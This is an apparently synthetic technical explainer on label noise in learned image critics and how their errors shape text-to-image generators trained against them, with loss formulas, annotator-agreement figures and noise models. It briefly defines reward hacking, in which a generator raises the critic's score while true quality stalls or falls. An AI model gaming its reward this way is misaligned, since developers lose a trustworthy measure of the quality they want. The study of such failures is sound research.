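# Label noise in learned image critics and its effect on generators trained against them

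## What is a learned image critic, and how does its score train a generator?

A learned image critic is a model trained on labelled images to judge an image, usually together with its text prompt. It returns a score or a verdict on how good the image is, how well it fits the prompt, or whether it has a visible fault. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers of image generators (models that turn a prompt into a picture) use critics instead and train the generator to raise the critic's score. Some of the labels used to train a critic are wrong. Label noise is the disagreement between the recorded label and the judgement it was meant to record. It is unrelated to the random noise that diffusion models, a common type of generator, add to images and learn to remove. Label noise matters because the generator can learn, through the score, whatever the critic learned from wrong labels.

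ArtifactReward is a small-scale example of how labels shape a critic and how the critic's score is used to train a generator. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) built it in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* to detect artifacts, which are visible faults of generation such as a duplicated limb or a warped tennis racket. They collected about 200 generated images, labelled as clean or faulty. The critic is an off-the-shelf vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). Its weights stay fixed, and the labels are used to refine the question it is given. The initial question is whether the image has artifacts that look unrealistic. An automatic procedure tries the question on the labelled images and gathers the cases where the answer contradicts the label. It then uses a language model to diagnose those failures and rewrite the question, and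 keeps the rewrites that fit the labels best. Hong and colleagues add the resulting score to other rewards while training Janus-Pro, an image generator.

Every score that Janus-Pro receives from this critic therefore depends on about 200 labels. If one of those labels is wrong and the model had the image right, the image is grouped with the failures, and the rewriting step tries to correct an error that the model didn't make.

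In *SynArtifact*, Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had earlier changed the critic's weights, which is the more usual approach. They labelled 768 images with artifacts and 542 without, fine-tuned a vision-language model on most of them to name the faults in a picture, and used its answers to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. The reward rises as the critic's answer gets closer to "No artifacts" and falls as it gets closer to the names of the faults.

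### Kinds of critic

Many critics are preference scorers built on an image-text encoder such as CLIP, the best known. The encoder turns an image and a caption into vectors in a shared space, where an image and a fitting caption lie close together. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) ran a web app in which people typed a prompt, received two images and picked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the person chose again. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of two images for one prompt and a label for which is better. Fine-tuning CLIP on 583,747 such examples produced PickScore, which scores an image by taking the inner product of the prompt and image vectors and multiplying it by a learned constant.

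HPS v2, the critic in *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), is also a CLIP model fine-tuned on preferences. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a different encoder, BLIP, and adds a small network that turns the combined image and text features into one number. Its annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, which gave 136,892 pairs. A ranking of nine images contains up to 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can add many related errors to the data. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) still trains on preference pairs but replaces the encoder with a vision-language model.

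Another family of critics computes the score from a vision-language model's answer to a yes/no question. VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. ArtifactReward uses a question about faults, so the good answer is "no" and the score is $p_{\text{no}}/(p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}})$. The main critic in *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) receives two images for the same prompt, and its score is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether one is better than the other.

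Object detectors can also serve as rewards. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) runs a detector on the image and averages its confidence over the objects mentioned in the prompt. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards counting with $1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects specified in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number the detector finds. If the prompt specifies four cats and the detector finds three, the reward is 0.75. Such detectors learn from labels for objects and their locations, not from judgments of image quality. *DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a detector for faults, which gives every pixel a probability of belonging to an artifact.

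### The two training losses

For preference pairs the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,x_w,\,x_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(c,x_w)-r(c,x_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_w$ the image labelled as the winner, $x_l$ the loser, and $r$ the critic's score. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the labelled pairs. The term $\sigma(r(c,x_w)-r(c,x_l))$ is the critic's probability that the labelled winner is the better image. If the winner scores 2 points above the loser, that probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13. PickScore's loss is equivalent for a clear choice, and for a tie it pulls both probabilities towards one half.

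This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. A critic of this type therefore never learns a threshold for acceptable quality. Even when both images in a pair show six-fingered hands, one is still marked as the winner.

Pass/fail labels call for the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\big[y\log p(x)+(1-y)\log(1-p(x))\big]$$

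The label $y$ is 1 if image $x$ passes and 0 if it fails, $p(x)$ is the critic's probability of a pass, and the average is over the labelled images. For each image, the label sets one of the two terms to zero. Hong and colleagues use the same expression to choose among candidate questions, but they drop the minus sign, maximise the result, and use 1 to mean "has artifacts". Cao and colleagues apply cross-entropy to the words of the critic's written answer.

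Wu and colleagues combine the two losses in a version of their critic that scores one image at a time. To help training converge, they add a lightly weighted cross-entropy term to the Bradley-Terry loss. This term treats every preferred image as a "yes" and every rejected image as a "no". It therefore turns a relative judgement into an absolute one that no annotator made, and the better of two poor images is still labelled "yes".

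### From score to generator

Most ways of training against a critic aim at some version of one objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

The generator $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, is treated as a probability distribution over images for prompt $c$. The first term is the average score of its images. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the generator as it was before this training began. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the generator's images and is zero when the two distributions match. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

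The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the critic's score rises while the true objective, the human judgement that the critic stands in for, stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues also use the term for a loss of diversity, where each image may look fine but they all look alike. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) says the penalty "anchors" the generator to its starting point and so preserves its general abilities. But the penalty depends only on distance from the reference, so it holds back a real improvement as much as an exploit, and it does not correct a faulty score. Some methods, such as that of Xu and colleagues, instead mix in the generator's original training loss.

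Two of the ways to train a generator on a critic's score, group-relative policy gradients and backpropagation through the critic, use an online reward. An online reward is a score computed on the generator's new outputs during training and used to update the generator.

**Group-relative policy gradients.** A policy gradient makes high-scoring samples more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the group-relative version, usually called GRPO, the generator makes $G$ images for one prompt, the critic scores each, and image $i$ receives an "advantage":

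$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

where $R_i$ is its score, and $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the group's $G$ scores. The update raises the probability of images with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, with a clipping rule that limits the size of each step. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this loop as the generic recipe for flow models, a close relative of diffusion models. A flow model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise to the image, which leaves nothing to reinforce along the way, so Liu and colleagues add randomness to each step in a manner that keeps the overall distribution of images the same.

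Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a tiny error in the critic can decide which images the generator learns from when the images in a group are nearly equal in quality. For example, four images with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give exactly the same advantages. Zhang, Tzeng and their co-authors normalise over a whole batch of prompts instead, because separate statistics for each of their millions of training prompts were impractical.

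Policy gradients need only a number per image. The critic can be a black box, a counting rule or a detector followed by arithmetic.

If the critic is differentiable, the generator can be trained by backpropagation, which calculates how each pixel should change to raise the score and then carries that calculation back through the generation steps to the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, do this through the full sampling process and also in less computationally demanding versions that cover only the last step or last few steps. Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, stops generation at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there and backpropagates the critic's score for that prediction. Wang and colleagues backpropagate their whole map of artifact probabilities, so the generator gets a signal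 about specific regions, such as a hand, as well as about the whole picture. Backpropagation gives the generator far more information per image than a single number would, including information about the critic's mistakes.

**Best-of-$n$ selection** draws $n$ images for a prompt and keeps the one that the critic scores highest. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with $n=64$. The critic scores fresh images, but the generator's weights don't change, so this isn't an online reward in the sense used here. Critic errors still have an effect because selection favours images whose scores are too high, but the damage is limited because the kept image is always one of $n$ from an unchanged generator. Selection becomes training when the generator is fine-tuned on the selected images. If the generator makes a new batch after each round, as in one of the methods that Clark and colleagues survey, the reward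 is online.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** DPO learns from the preference pairs with no separate critic at all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, set out the derivation. The objective above has a known best solution, in which each image's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving for the score gives

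$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

where $Z(c)$ is the rescaling constant for the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

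Training on this raises the generator's probability of the labelled winner relative to the loser, measured against the reference model. Diffusion models don't readily provide these probabilities, so Diffusion-DPO instead compares how well the trained model and the reference remove added noise from each image. Standard DPO has no online reward because the pairs are fixed in advance, though online variants exist and Liu and colleagues compare their method with some. In standard DPO, a wrong label acts on the generator directly and can train it to favour the worse image of a pair, but there is no separate critic that scores the generator's new images.

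### Three causes of a bad score

A critic makes a false positive when it gives a bad image a good score, and a false negative when it gives a good image a bad score. Papers on artifact detectors often use these terms the other way round, because in those papers a "positive" is a fault. Label noise is only one possible cause of either error.

The label may be wrong. Zhang, Liu and their co-authors show a pair of images from the Pick-a-Pic data for the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water". They judge the left-hand image obviously better, both as a picture and as a match to the prompt, but the right-hand image is labelled as preferred.

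A critic can also miss a fault because its labels were never meant to record it. Wang and colleagues define artifacts as distorted shapes, unreasonable content such as extra limbs, and watermarks. They exclude faults that take complex reasoning to notice, such as an object floating without support, so a detector that reproduced their labels perfectly would still not flag a floating teacup. A reward for object counts misses far more faults, since a malformed cat still counts as one cat. Relabelling under the same instructions would not help in either case.

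Or the image may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the critic is extrapolating. Ma and colleagues argue that earlier preference scorers have this problem because their training images came mainly from diffusion models of the Stable Diffusion family, which makes the scorers a poor guide to the output of newer types of generator. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they added real photographs to their detector's training data as examples of clean images. False alarms on photographs dropped, but the improvement carried over only partly to synthetic images.

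Checking the labels distinguishes these cases. If a careful second annotator following the same instructions overturns the labels on images like the one in question, the labels were wrong. If the annotator confirms them and the image is still plainly bad, the instructions set the wrong criteria. If there are no similar labeled images to check, the critic's score was extrapolated from dissimilar images.

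Real cases don't always fit one of these three causes exactly. In the artifact datasets that Wang and colleagues started from, most of the hands came from weak generators and were malformed. A detector trained on this data learned to flag nearly every hand, including good ones, even though the labels could all be correct and malformed hands were among the defects it was meant to find. The last cause is the closest match, because the data had too few well-formed hands for the detector to learn what one looks like.

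## Where do wrong labels come from, and how common are they?

Whether a label is wrong depends on whose judgement the makers of the dataset wanted to record. Pick-a-Pic records the choice of the person who typed the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues point out that this person has an idea for an image, and the prompt may leave part of it out. A stranger who would have picked the other image therefore hasn't shown that the label is wrong. ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward, instead records the judgements of annotators whom Xu and colleagues recruited through a data-labelling company and trained on written criteria, so a second annotator who applies the same criteria is a fair check on the first.

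Zhang and colleagues, in *When Preferences Diverge*, use two pairs from Pick-a-Pic to distinguish labeling errors from differences in taste. The Titanic pair is their example of an error, which they attribute to causes such as laziness or misunderstanding the task. The other pair has the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". The right-hand image is labeled the winner, but when they asked 25 people of different ages and genders, 18 preferred the left. The other seven agreed with the label, and whoever wrote the prompt may have shared their taste.

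Zhang and colleagues report a poll only for the cat-girl pair, and with 25 people the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten. Their verdict on the Titanic pair rests on their own judgment. The user who labeled that pair most likely made a slip, but only that user could confirm it.

Differences in taste become label noise when a single critic is trained for all users. Pick-a-Pic includes user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most preference pairs, holding out 50 pairs per user as a test. An unusual choice gives that user's reward correct information about their taste. PickScore takes only the prompt and the image as input, so it has no way to link the choice to that user, and the choice contradicts what most other users would have picked.

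Labels decided by majority vote still reflect the taste of the particular group that voted. In HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3, about 89% of the annotators are between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues count this as an advantage because people of that age know current fashions, but it also means that a critic trained on these annotators' votes learns the taste of younger adults.

### Hurried choices and near-ties

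Kirstain and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media to use Pick-a-Pic. They banned anyone who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once, and they capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit they occasionally raised. The training set averages about 133 examples per user, so a careless user near the cap could contribute several times the average share. But a person who clicks at a normal speed without reading the prompt would pass all these checks.

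For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues screened annotators before they started. Twenty professional artists had annotated 600 pairs, and each candidate had to match the reference answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. A random guesser would pass about once in 170 attempts. But the test doesn't measure how carefully people work afterwards. In two sample records in the supplement, response times range from about 1 second to about 23. One second is very little time to read a prompt and compare two images on detail, artistry and aesthetics, the criteria in the guideline. A quick answer can still be right on an easy pair, though, and nearly all the annotators in both records agreed.

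Near-ties give unstable labels even when annotators are careful. If someone sees no real difference between two images but must pick a winner, the label is close to random. In the test data of *Human Preference Score v2*, annotators agreed less when the two images came from models of similar quality than when one model was much better. Kirstain and colleagues tried three interfaces in their pilot: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with a tie option. The version with a tie option gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged.

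Some apparently contradictory labels in Pick-a-Pic are correct. The app pits each winner against a new rival, so an image can beat a poor rival and then lose to a better one. *Aligning Diffusion Models with Noise-Conditioned Perception* (2024) reports that a large portion of the images in version 2 of the dataset win one pair and lose another, and describes such examples as contradictory.

### Several qualities in one label

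An annotator must pick one winner even when one image has beautiful light but a malformed hand and the other has a correct hand but looks dull. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such holistic labels are a severe source of noise because they compress aesthetics, fidelity of detail and match to the prompt into a single bit. Their training method treats pairs where these qualities conflict as unlabelled.

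The HPDv3 guideline lists detail, text, artistry and aesthetics "and other dimensions", and tells annotators to "not only consider the text and image correlation", but it doesn't give weights. Two conscientious annotators can therefore choose differently because one cares more about hands and the other about light. Neither label is wrong as a record of overall preference. But the labels become a problem when a developer uses the resulting critic to detect faults, because annotators may have preferred an image with a malformed hand for its other qualities.

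Xu and colleagues had annotators rate each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the set. Their written guide explains how to weigh these criteria when they conflict. The ratings and the guide make the ranking more consistent, but a critic trained only on the final ranking still gets no direct information about why an image won.

People can apply even narrow, explicit instructions differently. In the human study for *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators checked objects, counts, colours and positions against the prompt. They were told not to favour an image for being more realistic or attractive unless the prompt called for it, and they could declare a tie. Agreement was fairly good on average, but it ranged from 0.405 to 0.874 between pairs of annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is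 what chance would produce.

### Where does an artifact begin?

Reviewers often disagree with artifact labels for hands, even though these should be more objective than preferences because people know how many fingers a hand has. In *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) had ten people each review 600 images, 200 from each of three existing artifact datasets (MagicBench, HAD and AbHuman), and judge whether a hand was faulty. The majority vote flagged only 61.8% of the images that the datasets label as faulty. Of the images it flagged, 19% had a clean label in the dataset.

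Burgess and colleagues treat the dataset labels as correct and present these results as a measure of human performance. One could equally treat the results as an audit of the datasets. Assuming half of the 600 images carry a fault label, the vote and the labels differ on about 26% of the 600, and the results don't show which is right in those cases. The original annotators of two of the three datasets drew boxes around faults, which may have made them look more closely than people giving a quick yes or no.

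The images on which the ten people split five to five show why the task is difficult. Several contain tiny or blurred hands. In one, an object partly hides the hand, and in another the hand is slightly too big. One image shows a robot with deformed hands, although the question was about human hands. A better annotator could settle some of these by zooming in, but annotators would need a clearer instruction to label the robot.

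Dataset makers also define defects differently. AIGC-HA, another benchmark that Burgess and colleagues use, has categories only for missing and extra body parts, and it labels some hands as missing that other datasets would call deformed. HAD separates mild from severe deformities. Converting one scheme into another can reverse a label. When Burgess and colleagues reduced SynArtifact's labels to human anatomy, an image with illegible lettering and a well-drawn person changed from faulty to clean. The new label is correct for a detector of bad anatomy but wrong for a critic of overall quality.

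*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider definition of an artifact. In its dataset, X-AIGD, annotators outlined 18,202 artifacts in about 3,000 generated images, using seven categories that include violations of common sense and of physics. The floating teacup that DiffDoctor's labels leave out could therefore count as an artifact in X-AIGD without any annotator making a mistake.

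Three people annotate each X-AIGD image in turn, each adding any faults the previous ones missed, and nobody removes a mark that a later annotator disputes. This should reduce the number of missed faults, which leave a bad image labelled as good (a false positive of the label), but it also lets false alarms accumulate. To check the marks, three other people scored those from a sample of the images as 0 for no artifact, 0.5 for ambiguous or 1 for clear. Most scores were high, and a small proportion of marks were disputed. Xiao and colleagues recommend filtering or down-weighting the doubtful marks before training.

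### Labels written by other models

Human labels are expensive, so developers sometimes use a model to label images instead. *DeDPO* (2026) considers a small set of human preferences and a larger set of pairs labelled by a cheap model. Treating the model's labels as human ones gives a biased estimate of the training loss, because they do not always match human preferences. If the differences follow a pattern, adding more model-labelled pairs does not remove the bias.

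Burgess and colleagues compared GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about artifacts in images of people with the labels in five benchmarks. When asked directly whether an image had a fault, GPT-4o caught on average 13.5% of the images labelled faulty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 43.5%. About four in five of the images that each model called faulty were also labelled faulty. A developer who used these answers as training labels would therefore mark most of the faulty images as good. GPT-4o's rate rose to 86.5% when Burgess and colleagues gave it labelled examples, better instructions and separate questions for each kind of fault, so much of the problem was how they had first asked.

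Letting a model write the labelling instructions can add to the bias. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote prompts using a standard method, 96% of them told the labeller to report a fault only when confident, and none encouraged it to catch every possible fault.

Models also miss some kinds of artifact much more than others. Xiao and colleagues scored several models on X-AIGD using F1, which combines the share of faults found with the share of reports that are correct. GPT-4o scored 91.7 out of 100 on malformed symbols, where random guessing scores 30.6, but only 9.3 on unnatural textures, where random guessing scores 29.9. Labels from such a model would be good for malformed symbols and nearly useless for textures. This error is systematic because it depends on a recognisable property of the image.

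Model-written labels can also wrongly mark good images as faulty. Xiao and colleagues examined FakeVLM and FakeReasoning, two detectors of AI-generated images whose developers trained them on explanations from other models. Both detectors often reported overly smooth surfaces or excessive saturation in images without those faults, and Xiao and colleagues think these errors probably came from the explanations. Both audits cover models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may detect more, so a developer would have to measure the current labeller's errors directly.

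### Labels on older generators' images

When a better generator appears, a correct label stays correct but covers less of what a critic has to judge. *FestDPO* (2026) still uses version 2 of Pick-a-Pic, whose 851,293 pairs show images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. An annotator may have preferred one of those images because the other had a gross distortion that current generators seldom produce. The standard for pass/fail labels can also change. An annotator who passed a slightly soft face in 2023 might fail it next to today's images, and the old label would then no longer record the judgement the developer wants.

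Ma and colleagues trained their critic on older datasets one at a time and tested it on HPDv3 pairs, which include real photographs and images from newer generators. The critic agreed with the labels on 63.4% of pairs after training on ImageRewardDB, 64.9% after Pick-a-Pic and 66.6% after HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPS v2. After training on their full mixture, it agreed on 76.9%. The gap isn't due only to the age of the images, because the mixture also contains pairs annotated in the same way as the test set.

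### What agreement figures measure

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can look high for a trivial reason. If two people each pass 90% of images at random, they agree on 82% of them without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If those two people agreed on 90% of the images, kappa would be $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82)\approx0.44$. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two annotators. When people must choose between two images shown in random positions, chance agreement is about one half, so 65% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.3.

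Ties can greatly change measured agreement between annotators. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of images. When two annotators both chose a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa with ties as a third label was only 0.49. Correcting 83.8% for chance gives about 0.68, so most of the remaining drop to 0.49 comes from cases where one annotator saw a tie and another saw a winner. Labels that are too noisy to trust individually can still rank two generators reliably when combined. In this study, each annotator's labels separately favoured the same generator on all five sets of prompts.

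Kappa can also be lower even when majority agreement is not. For *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators graded their preference between two sets of eight images. Kappa was 0.57 and 0.58 for two collections of captions but 0.33 for a third, even though a majority of the annotators agreed at least as often for the third as for the other two.

The main datasets report agreement in ways that are hard to compare:

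| Dataset | People per item | Reported agreement | Control on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | No figure in Ma and colleagues' comparison of datasets | 65.3% between annotators, 71.2% between researchers | Inspectors check each annotation and return invalid ones |
| Pick-a-Pic | 1, the author of the prompt | 68.0% match between outside judges and the label; random guessing scores 56.8% | Bans for abuse; one label leaves no agreement to filter on |
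| HPDv2 | 10, according to Ma and colleagues | 59.9%, according to Ma and colleagues | Checkers test the quality of the annotation |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19; one user's choice for Midjourney pairs | 76.5% | 90% agreement threshold; above 95% confidence for training |
| X-AIGD | 3 in succession | Confidence scores from 3 other people on a sample | None for disagreement; all marks stay |
| MagicBench, HAD and AbHuman (hands only) | 10 in Burgess and colleagues' relabelling | Mean kappa of 0.639 between pairs of people | Majority vote |

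By "convergence", Ma and colleagues seem to mean agreement between pairs of annotators. It can't be the average size of the majority, because ten people tossing coins would produce an average majority of 62.3%, which is above the figure for HPDv2. The 76.5% for HPDv3 must either include image pairs that failed the 90% threshold or measure something different from the threshold.

The 95% filter is equally hard to interpret. If it applied to vote share, it would keep only unanimous pairs, because with 9 to 19 voters a single dissenter brings the share below 95%. But one of the two sample records lists a confidence of 0.98 for a pair on which eight of nine people agreed. The other lists 19 out of 19 as 94.7%, which is the figure for 18 out of 19. The filter also covers only part of HPSv3's training data. About 43% of the 1.52 million training pairs come from the new annotation, while a third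 come from Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney, where the label is one user's choice.

None of these percentages is an error rate. Suppose that 72% of people truly prefer one image, as in the cat-girl poll, and that every annotator records their own preference correctly, so the error rate is zero. Two annotators then agree with probability $0.72^2+0.28^2\approx0.60$, almost exactly the HPDv2 figure. Now suppose that one image is better by a standard everyone accepts, and that each annotator independently gets it wrong 28% of the time. Agreement is again about 60%, although the error rate is now 28%.

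High agreement doesn't rule out error, since ten people can all overlook the same tiny malformed hand. For an image-editing benchmark, *EditScore* (2025) had two experts discuss each item, and full agreement on the consistency criterion improved by 12.12%. Discussion can correct a slip, but it can also lead the less confident expert to give way. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) instead increased the number of annotations from three to six when scores for an image's match to its prompt differed by two points or more.

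The outside judges for Pick-a-Pic were friends and colleagues of the research team. Kirstain et al. gave them half a point when either the judge's choice or the label, but not both, was a tie. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and a perfect match is 1, the judges' 68.0% agreement with the labels comes to about 0.26. The shortfall must come partly from errors by the original users, partly from errors by the judges, and partly from the judges not knowing what the user had in mind. PickScore matched the labels slightly better than the judges did, at 70.5%, so the labels contain patterns that outsiders don't reproduce.

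In ImageRewardDB, researchers agreed with a single annotator 65.3% of the time and with the majority of annotators 73.4% of the time, which suggests that voting partly cancels out individual slips and quirks. But in the same table, single annotators agreed with that majority only 53.9% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. Xu and colleagues drew their test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, so the test labels are probably cleaner than the training labels.

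The published agreement figures for the four preference datasets don't measure the share of wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues use a starting share of 10% minority labels when they explain their experiment with deliberately flipped preferences, but they don't present it as a measurement of Pick-a-Pic. They also warn that real minority labels are probably spread unevenly, depending on how hard a pair is to judge and on the quality of the data. Showing the same user the same pair again some weeks later would separate slips from stable preferences, because slips should rarely recur.

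## What does a mislabelled example do to the critic?

With plenty of data, a critic trained with cross-entropy on pass/fail labels learns to predict how often annotators pass images of a given kind, because any other prediction gives a higher average loss. If the annotators make mistakes, that rate can differ from how often such images deserve to pass.

Let $\eta$ be the true chance that an image is clean. Let $a$ be the labels' false-positive rate, which is the chance that an annotator passes a faulty image, and $b$ their false-negative rate, the chance that an annotator fails a clean one. A "pass" label comes either from a clean image judged correctly or from a faulty image judged wrongly, so a well-fitted critic learns

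$$\tilde\eta=(1-b)\,\eta+a\,(1-\eta)=a+(1-a-b)\,\eta$$

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove this in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* for the general case where $a$ and $b$ can differ from image to image.

### Constant error rates and varying ones

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all images, the formula is a straight line in $\eta$. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, the line slopes upwards, so a better image still gets a higher score. With $a=b=0.1$, the scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1.

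Even very poor labels can pass this test. If half of the images were faulty, the direct answers that Burgess and colleagues got from GPT-4o would have an $a$ of about 0.87 and a $b$ of about 0.03. A critic trained on those answers would give every image a score between roughly 0.87 and 0.97, but it would still rank the images correctly if GPT-4o's error rates were the same for every image.

They weren't, since GPT-4o recognised malformed symbols far better than unnatural textures. Rates that vary with the image can reverse the ranking, as in this toy example with invented numbers:

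| Kind of image | True chance of being clean ($\eta$) | $a$ | $b$ | What the critic learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, looks clean | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary, with artifacts | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Glossy, with artifacts | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.9025 |

Annotators like the glossy finish and overlook the faults. The critic therefore scores glossy images with artifacts above ordinary clean ones, although $a+b$ is below 1 for every kind of image in the table. If the glossy kind makes up 2% of the data, the share of wrong labels rises only from 10% to about 11.5%. That difference would be hard to notice in an audit of a random sample of labels.

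With the other numbers unchanged, faulty glossy images would score above ordinary clean ones, a full reversal, only if annotators passed more than about 86% of the faulty glossy images. Lower error rates still do harm. If annotators pass half of the faulty glossy images, the critic scores them 0.52, far above the 0.14 it gives ordinary images with artifacts and slightly above its score for an ordinary image with an even chance of being clean.

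A critic can also give the right verdict on every image and still rank the images wrongly. Menon and colleagues show that the best verdict at a cutoff of 0.5 is the same as with correct labels if each image's chance of being mislabelled is below one half and doesn't depend on whether the image is truly clean or faulty. That chance can vary from image to image, which can change the ranking. For example, a well-drawn hand in deep shadow might have $\eta=0.95$ and a 40% chance of a wrong label, while a mediocre but easily judged picture has $\eta=0.7$ and a 5% chance. The critic learns 0.59 for the hand and 0.68 for the mediocre picture. Both correctly pass, but the worse one has the higher score. This matters for a generator whose reward is the score itself, though it would hardly matter for a filter that only removes failures.

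The same result makes strict cutoffs unreliable. Suppose a developer wants only images that are at least 90% likely to be clean. With a 10% chance of a wrong label, the matching cutoff on the critic's output is 0.82, and with a 30% chance it is 0.66. If difficult images are mislabelled more often than easy ones, no single cutoff works for both.

Menon and colleagues prove that error rates can vary between images without changing the ranking if they depend only on how good the image is, peak at borderline images and fall towards both extremes, with a further condition on how far the two rates can differ. They tried noise of this kind on photographs of handwritten digits, training a simple linear model to tell 6 from 7. With 16% of the training labels flipped, the model was right on 98.7% of correctly labelled test images, and with 30% flipped, on 94.5%. The task was easy, and they had removed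 the digits that a straight boundary couldn't separate, but the result shows that many wrong labels can do little damage when they fall on images that are hard to judge. In the glossy example, by contrast, the wrong labels fall on images that are plainly faulty.

### Flipped preference pairs

Label noise in preference pairs can be described by a single error rate, because which image appears on the left is arbitrary. An annotator who favours the left-hand image makes more mistakes when the right-hand one is better. If the annotator errs 30% of the time in that case and 10% of the time when the left-hand image is better, placing the images at random gives an average flip rate of 20%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a stated condition, training with noise that favours one label is equivalent to training with noise that has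 a single rate.

Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer image A to image B, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the recorded label is flipped. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the probability in the noisy data as

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

In a Bradley-Terry critic, $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. A critic that fits the noisy probability exactly learns the gap $\tilde\Delta=\log\big(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)\big)$ instead. If the true gap is 2, then $p$ is 0.88. With 20% of labels flipped, $\tilde p$ is 0.73 and the learned gap is about 0.99. Larger gaps shrink more:

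| True gap | Gap learned with 20% flips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.38 |

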